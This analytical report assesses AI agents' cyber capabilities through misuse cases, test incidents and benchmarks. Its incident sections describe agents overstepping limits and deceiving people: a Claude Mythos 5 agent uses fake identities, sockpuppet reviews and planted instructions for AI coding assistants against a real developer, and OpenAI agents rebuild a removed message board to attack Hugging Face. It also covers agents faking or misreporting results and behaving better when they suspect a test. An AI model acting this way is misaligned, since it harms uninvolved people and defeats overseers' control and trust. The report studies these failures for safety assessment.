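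Investigators also learn only about the attacks they detect, and noisy attacks are easier to detect. This could explain Google's view, reported by Otto, that the new tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, though that view may be correct. Suppose investigators detect eight of ten noisy automated campaigns but only two of ten quiet ones. They may conclude that automated attacks are usually noisy, although half were quiet.

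Failures go unreported for a different reason. They rarely make interesting case studies. In October 2026, the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated. Counting only the successful attacks would greatly overstate AI's skill at writing them.

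For that reason, GTG-50029 is one of the more informative cases. Anthropic tracked 42 organisations that the activist targeted and found that the activist got into at least 14, or one in three. This rate is much higher than in the 2025 espionage campaign, but it doesn't show that agents have improved, because political websites and government agencies aren't equally hard to break into.

Counting every known attack of a certain type avoids some of these problems. Google counted 22 software flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Hand-picking can't explain that rise, although better detection might explain part of it. The count doesn't distinguish flaws that agents found alone from those that people found with AI's help.

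Case reports also lack a comparison group. Anthropic defines the "uplift" from AI as how much more harm attackers do with it than without it, in speed, scale and depth, but nobody observed the same attackers without it. Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an expert judgement. It is most convincing for the lone activist. GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 might have achieved a good deal without Claude. The first appears to belong to an experienced state espionage service, and one of the students in the second had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

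## Incidents in which agents went further than they were asked

Readers of a misuse report rarely see what the operators typed, so they can't tell how much of the planning was human. Organisations that test agents can tell from their own logs, because they wrote the instructions themselves. In 2026 several of them discovered that their agents had attacked real people or companies without being asked to. One of the most detailed accounts, from AISI, covers a test that ran from 25 to 28 July.

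AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, to compare an established range with a new one. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

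### An attack on the wrong project

In the most serious case, the agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target system was getting software from GitHub, a public website where developers share code, and searched there for related projects. It settled on one whose developers had no connection to the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes the mistake to coincidental matches in keywords and network data.

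The agent hadn't properly checked this choice, and everything afterwards depended on it. Even if the agent had fully succeeded, it would have put its code on strangers' computers without getting any closer to the data it was looking for.

The agent planned to hide malicious code in a change to the project. It opened an account under a false identity and submitted the change as an ordinary bug fix. Using invented names, it emailed the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. According to Willison (2026), who draws on AISI's technical report, the agent also posted a fake automated notice that the change was already approved, intended for the next AI agent to come along.

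Then a member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It planned to post the review a few minutes after its denial, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second. The agent also passed the malicious code off as an honest mistake, claimed to have fixed it and put a new version in its place.

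After the maintainer refused the change, the agent considered returning under a new identity and, XenoSpectrum reports, kept going until it ran out of tokens. The sequence took about 34.5 hours. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the stranger had opened its code. In several cases, AISI writes, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

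AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. It ended all of them within an hour of the alert.

### Who chose the steps

AISI set the goal and the conditions, and after that no person steered the agent. If one counts decisions, as in the database move, the agent made all the rest, including the choice of target, method and false identities and how to answer the accusation. Critics of the report on the 2025 espionage campaign could reasonably suspect that the operators had done more than Anthropic could see, but nobody can raise that suspicion here.

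The agent was clearly the main actor, but it wasn't a very good one, since it spent most of a day and a half on a route that couldn't have worked. As in the vending machine run that ended with a letter to the FBI, the trouble began when the agent acted on a belief it should have checked.

The same log contains all four behaviours an observer would look for, though some are easier to explain away than others. The run was long because the scaffold kept calling the model until the tokens ran out, but that doesn't explain why the agent answered an accusation of malware with a false witness. The agent also researched the maintainers, saw signs that they worked with AI coding tools, and then wrote instructions for those tools.

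This incident provides better evidence of adaptation than most of the simulated-network tests, few of which had an opponent who reacted. When a stranger exposed the agent's code, the agent changed both the code and its story. However, it still lost to its opponents, who were ordinary developers rather than a security team.

In a separate run, iTnews reports, an agent left the login details of its own GitHub account in a public place so that other agents on the same challenge could reuse them, and later added written instructions on how to coordinate. AISI confirmed that later agents found and used accounts and material left in this way. This meets the strict definition of self-documentation. It is also better evidence of initiative than the organized files from the espionage campaign, because AISI had meant the runs to be separate and no template required notes for later agents. The published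 reports don't show how much the later agents gained.

If some agents built on the work of others, the runs weren't independent, so "9 of 43" contains less information than it seems to.

### Why did it happen?

AISI's explanations are compatible with each other. The main one is that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and kept looking for a way to do it. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts it more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That is a fair account of the attacking, but AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the agent went well beyond that when it invented people to pressure a stranger.

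The task was also harder than AISI intended. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put part of the network off-limits, and the agent could not solve the challenge without using it. XenoSpectrum reports that Claude Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in 7 of them. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with actions on the real internet.) The error does not fully explain the unsanctioned behaviour, because AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

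Open internet access made the attacks on strangers possible, but it does less to explain why the agent attempted them. AISI enabled access for the whole evaluation, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within scope.

AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do online because it had thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions. The 7 out of 10 runs in which agents broke a rule about a simulated network suggest that an explicit prohibition wouldn't always have worked, although breaking that rule is less serious than attacking a real person. A later experiment tested more directly whether a prohibition works.

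### What the agent believed

The last explanation is that the agent thought the developers were fictional characters in an exercise. It did call them "personas". If it sincerely believed this, it made a factual mistake, and better information should have stopped it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tried giving the agent better information. They went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious change and condensed the history into a summary. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator producing all the responses so that nobody could be harmed. In parallel, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

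With about four additions, Claude Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing.)

An explicit prohibition helped far more than information about who would get hurt. That supports AISI's point about missing instructions, though 3 in 25 is a poor result for a rule stated that plainly. It also counts against the explanation that the model sincerely took the setting to be fictional, since the model could work out that the maintainer was real, at least when asked.

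An agent in the middle of a hard task may form no belief about its victim, rather than a false one, and that may be what happened here. Across the models that attacked in this experiment, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Claude Mythos 5 did give reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, many of them were bad:

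- The project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent. Plenty of human developers have such a file.
- The dates were in 2026, so the environment must be artificial. It was 2026.
- A fair exercise must have a solution, and every other route looked blocked, so this must be the intended one. That assumes what it sets out to prove.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that let the agent carry on. The model gave such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the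 task.

That is plausible but hard to prove. The maintainer was real, so a bad argument for that correct answer might have been easier to overlook. The researchers also had no access to the details of the model's training, and what a model writes in its reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

"Simulated" can also describe either the internet or the people on it. In the original run, the agent wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real" but treated the developers as part of the exercise. Those two views are compatible, because a tester could plant a fake developer on a real website. The agent therefore couldn't tell whether the developers were real just from knowing that the internet was.

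The scaffold may have made matters worse. Its summaries of the agent's earlier work used words such as "persona" and "sim", so each time it compressed the context, it made a guess about the maintainer look like an established fact. These words weren't necessary for the attacks, though, which continued when Järviniemi and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones in their experiments.

### Three beliefs, similar conduct

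In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during security tests. It attributed them largely to operational failures, because Claude had regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, although it did. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

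| Model | What it took the target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Part of a full copy of the internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
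| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a target it had identified as real, so an agent can behave this way without mistaking its target for a simulation. The model showed no doubt that it had permission. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

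Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 resemble AISI's. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Other copies of the model, shown single outputs from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. This suggests that the long pursuit of the task, rather than the evidence itself, caused the misreading. The internal research model stopped in the original run but carried on in most reruns, which makes its decision to stop less reassuring.

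None of the models seems to have had a goal beyond its assignment. Anthropic found no sign of one, and AISI proposes that the motive was to finish the task.

AISI and Anthropic have both given METR access to their transcripts for independent reviews, but METR doesn't seem to have published findings on either set of incidents yet.

### Agents that rebuilt what OpenAI removed

METR has already examined a larger case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were probably trying to find out how answers to a security test were scored, which makes the attack similar to the cheating METR has seen in benchmarks, but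 much more elaborate.

The agents had turned an internal OpenAI system for distributing software into their message board, and used it for weeks to share logins, attack methods and assignments. According to Scientific American, OpenAI then rebuilt the system, revoked the logins and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed working together. This is close to the test that the simulated networks lacked, because a defender took away something the agents relied on and they replaced it. The evidence would be even stronger if OpenAI had published how the agents discovered the loss and how many attempts they needed to recover.

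With so many agents, it is harder to say what "the main actor" was. Some agents refused to take part, and no single agent had to keep the whole operation going. The board did much of that, as a progress file does for one agent over many sessions.

Other cases are smaller or less well documented. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government heard about it only in September. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Sending a tip is a single act, so this case is some evidence that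 agents exceed their limits but very little evidence about whether they can carry out long operations.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating all these incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, some of Anthropic's tests had internet access by accident, and AISI granted access on purpose. Martin told Scientific American that the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them. But the differences matter less for the question of who chose the steps, because no person directed the attack in any of these tests.

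### Why the rates don't carry over

How often agents go further than they were asked depends heavily on the set-up. AISI's figure of 21% (nine runs out of 43) isn't a good estimate of the rate in a product, because AISI had told the models to attack something, switched off the filters and given them internet access, and in some runs had made the task impossible by the permitted route. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This isn't a good estimate either, because many of the runs probably had no internet access and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that did.

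Even tests designed to imitate these incidents disagree. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
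| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In Anthropic's own simulation, which recreated its Mythos 5 incident and others, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In the other test, the rate for the same models was 1% or less. The two tests count somewhat different things, but the gap is large enough that quoting either figure alone could mislead.

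A low rate can also have more than one cause. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack more often. The newest Claude models cited ethics and scope, but they were also much quicker to suspect a test than Claude Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic thinks better training may explain the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behave well because they suspect they are being tested.

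An agent that suspects it is in a test may behave better because it thinks an examiner is grading its conduct, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Testers can't easily tell which effect is larger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might have been more careful if it had thought the victims were real.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and released models have safeguards. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as severe. But few of those transcripts would have come from customers' everyday work. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal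 traffic from real use.

Milder overstepping also happens outside staged attacks. Part of what Anthropic reported in October came from its staff's own use of Claude. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many runs those 44 came from, or how many similar incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and the company didn't find it until August.

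## How benchmark scores compare with real operations

Real-world success rates are about as hard to predict from tests as rates of misconduct. The 2025 espionage campaign ran for days, when the best public models had 50% time horizons of about two hours. In ordinary office and software work, by contrast, models do worse than their scores suggest, and those with excellent scores hand in work that an employer would send back.

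The two-hour figure belongs to GPT-5. METR put it at 2 hours 17 minutes, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that collects such results. But the attackers used Claude. Anthropic's report doesn't name the model, and the tdko thread gives Claude Opus 4, released that May, a 50% horizon of only 80 minutes. (METR later raised GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours with new tasks, which is still a long way from days.)

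### Days of work from a model with an 80-minute horizon

A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI runs, so it needn't match the length of a campaign. The attackers' framework also split the work into smaller pieces. In the two examples that Anthropic timed, Claude did five tasks in one to four hours and nine steps in two to six hours, or roughly 12 to 48 minutes per task or step. A person might have needed longer, since agents usually work faster, but Claude presumably spent some of that time waiting for scans. Software tracked the overall state, so no single session had to keep track of the whole operation.

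The number of targets matters even more. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of breaking into any one organisation, and its operators send it against 30. On average it breaks into 15, and it has a 98% chance of breaking into at least 10. An engineer who uses the same agent to move a single database has a 50% chance of failure.

A real intrusion has several stages, which lowers the odds of completing the whole operation. The next table assumes four stages, each with a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. In the last two rows, a person or a program notices each failure and lets the agent retry that stage once.

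| What happens after a failed stage | Chance per target | Expected successes among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 6% | 1.9 |
| One retry, which works a quarter of the time | 15% | 4.6 |
| One retry, which works half the time | 32% | 9.5 |

The middle row matches the "handful" of intrusions that Anthropic confirmed, but many other assumptions would too, so the match doesn't establish the real success rates. The row still shows that a campaign can produce a handful of intrusions with a model that would usually fail to complete one on its own.

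The horizon predicts something similar. With an 80-minute horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example, a model succeeds 15% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 10 hours. If the risk of failure is instead constant throughout a task, the same 15% corresponds to a little under 4 hours. Either is a believable amount of work for breaking into a company, with people stepping in at the critical points. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have no defenders, but it makes what Anthropic describes plausible for a model with a short horizon.

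Spies can also tolerate more failure than most employers can, since they may not care much which 5 of the 30 organisations they get into. Failure still carries risk for them. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection.

### Code that passes the tests and still isn't finished

METR has twice compared automatic scoring with human judgement of the same work. In one comparison, reported in *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed 15 code changes that an agent had written for real software projects and found none ready to use. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each change, and 26 minutes for those that had passed every test.

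The second, larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that automatically tests agents' solutions to real programming problems from open-source projects. The Decoder reports that METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into three of these projects, to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR had them review human-written changes too and adjusted for this. According to daily.dev, the share of AI-written changes they would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

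METR (2026) studied agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

If human reviewers reject half of the work that passes automatic tests, whatever the task length, a model would have to pass the tests nearly every time for reviewers to accept its work half the time. Its time horizon under human judgement would shrink to the length of task at which it hardly ever fails the tests, which could be minutes instead of hours.

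How much these rejections matter for an operation depends on the maintainers' reasons, which included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to solve the actual problem. Damage to other parts of the program could ruin a database migration three stages later. Poor code quality might not matter in an attack, because the attacker's code only has to work once and nobody has to maintain it. So the gap between scores and real results is probably smaller for attackers than for companies.

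In its original paper on time horizons, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after METR adjusted for task length. But they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, which is another reason to trust the trend in time horizons more than their absolute values.

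One likely cause is the way companies train models. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is much harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time, both of which are common in long operations.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

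Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested a small part of that idea by giving six models tasks from five kinds of work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

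The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements in their tasks. A model could reach that score without finishing any task. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised all of this work, and that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This resembles the vending machine run in which an agent misread a late delivery, except that nothing went visibly wrong. The experiment finished and the report looked complete, but anyone who planned the next study around it would have started from a false result.

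Epoch AI repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others, and again none met the standard for these jobs. The first two fell short even though they lead Epoch AI's own general index of benchmark results.

Epoch AI had dropped one task from that test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that removes tasks once models can do them will keep showing failure. The grades also reflect the taste of one small research organisation, although most employers grade work to their own taste too.

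### Freelance projects and the limits of task length

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, using real freelance projects that include architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than eight months earlier. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

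Models' success rates here stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need for a project increased. Models could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art projects that take people hours. Across varied work, then, the time a person needs is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with them on older models:

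| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overstated the progress. Judging a project properly requires opening the files in professional software and looking around, which agents are still bad at. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

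Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't prove that an agent could run an operation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this benchmark and two others and finds their tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could automate whole professions.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview live up to its scores?

Security work allows another comparison because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, which used it on their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two abilities that people often confuse: finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw.

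Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that companies received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models had looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

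Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted real discoveries. In May, 21 major organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports a June total of around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release.

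Companies were also searching much harder, so that may overstate how much the model improved. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the model's effect from that of everything else. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that fixes rose from about 25 a month to about 65 when Firefox's developers used a new scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6. In April, with Mythos Preview in the same kind of scaffold, there were 423. Both the scaffold and the newer model seem to have made a large difference, although the comparison doesn't hold spending constant.

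The two abilities also place different demands on an agent. Many agents can search different parts of a program at the same time, so spending more can make up for limited skill. An attack usually needs several steps in the right order, and adding agents doesn't help much if none of them can complete one of those steps. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks. The clearer of Epoch AI's two findings is also the more relevant one for multi-stage operations.

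People still had to sort the results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws Mythos Preview and two other models flagged at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms. The rate fell after the company taught the models about its systems. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice. Neither problem would lower the score on a benchmark where a program only checks whether the attack works.

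### What developers count as proof

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would oblige them to add safeguards, and they revise these frameworks often. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can therefore reach "High" without being able to run an operation from start to finish. The "Critical" level includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

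Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a formal threshold for AI research but not for cyberattacks. The threshold was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Outside assessors still ask a similar question about its models, as METR did about Claude Mythos 5 in June.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI has 15 internal ranges. According to Epoch AI's review, a model passes a range if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts therefore has a 56% chance of passing, so a pass doesn't mean that the model is reliable. The rule still suits a safety test, because attackers can also try more than once.

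Several companies also report results on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security firm Irregular that counts single attempts. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's on Muse Spark both gave 0%.

A score of zero on a small number of runs is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row. If it attacked 30 real targets of the same difficulty once each, it would break into three on average.

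When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, but it treated the model as "High" because it couldn't rule this out. As models pass every available test, more decisions will have to be made this way, because a test can rule out an ability only if the model fails it. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire filled in by Anthropic and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

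Public scores can also understate what a model can do. On GDPx, a test of difficult professional work, safety filters sometimes block GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The resulting scores reflect what a customer can get the product to do, which may be well below what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the filters.

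### Incidents against benchmarks

There are good reasons to trust real incidents more than benchmark scores. Benchmark designers have to make sure that each task has a solution and a way to check it, which removes much of what makes real work hard. GTG-1002 had no such guarantee about the organisations it attacked. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, but neither problem arises in a real intrusion.

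However, failed attacks mostly go unreported, so a reported success could be the only one in three attempts or in three thousand. Nobody can rerun the incident with a different model or without the operator. The result also depends on the model, software and people together, and the four-stage table shows how much a retry can improve an unchanged model's results.

Better access to internal evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. METR saw a great deal of it about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

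One well-documented case shows more convincingly than any score that agents can do most of the hands-on work of breaking into a real company. But a controlled test such as Zero Energy is better for showing how much of the planning the model can do alone, because the testers know exactly what people contributed.

The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than either. A few months without a known attack after a model's release could mean that its safeguards worked, that attackers hadn't yet built the software they needed to use it, or that nobody had noticed the attacks. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview couldn't be very dangerous, since GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. The scores weren't really similar, and even equal scores would have left these explanations open.
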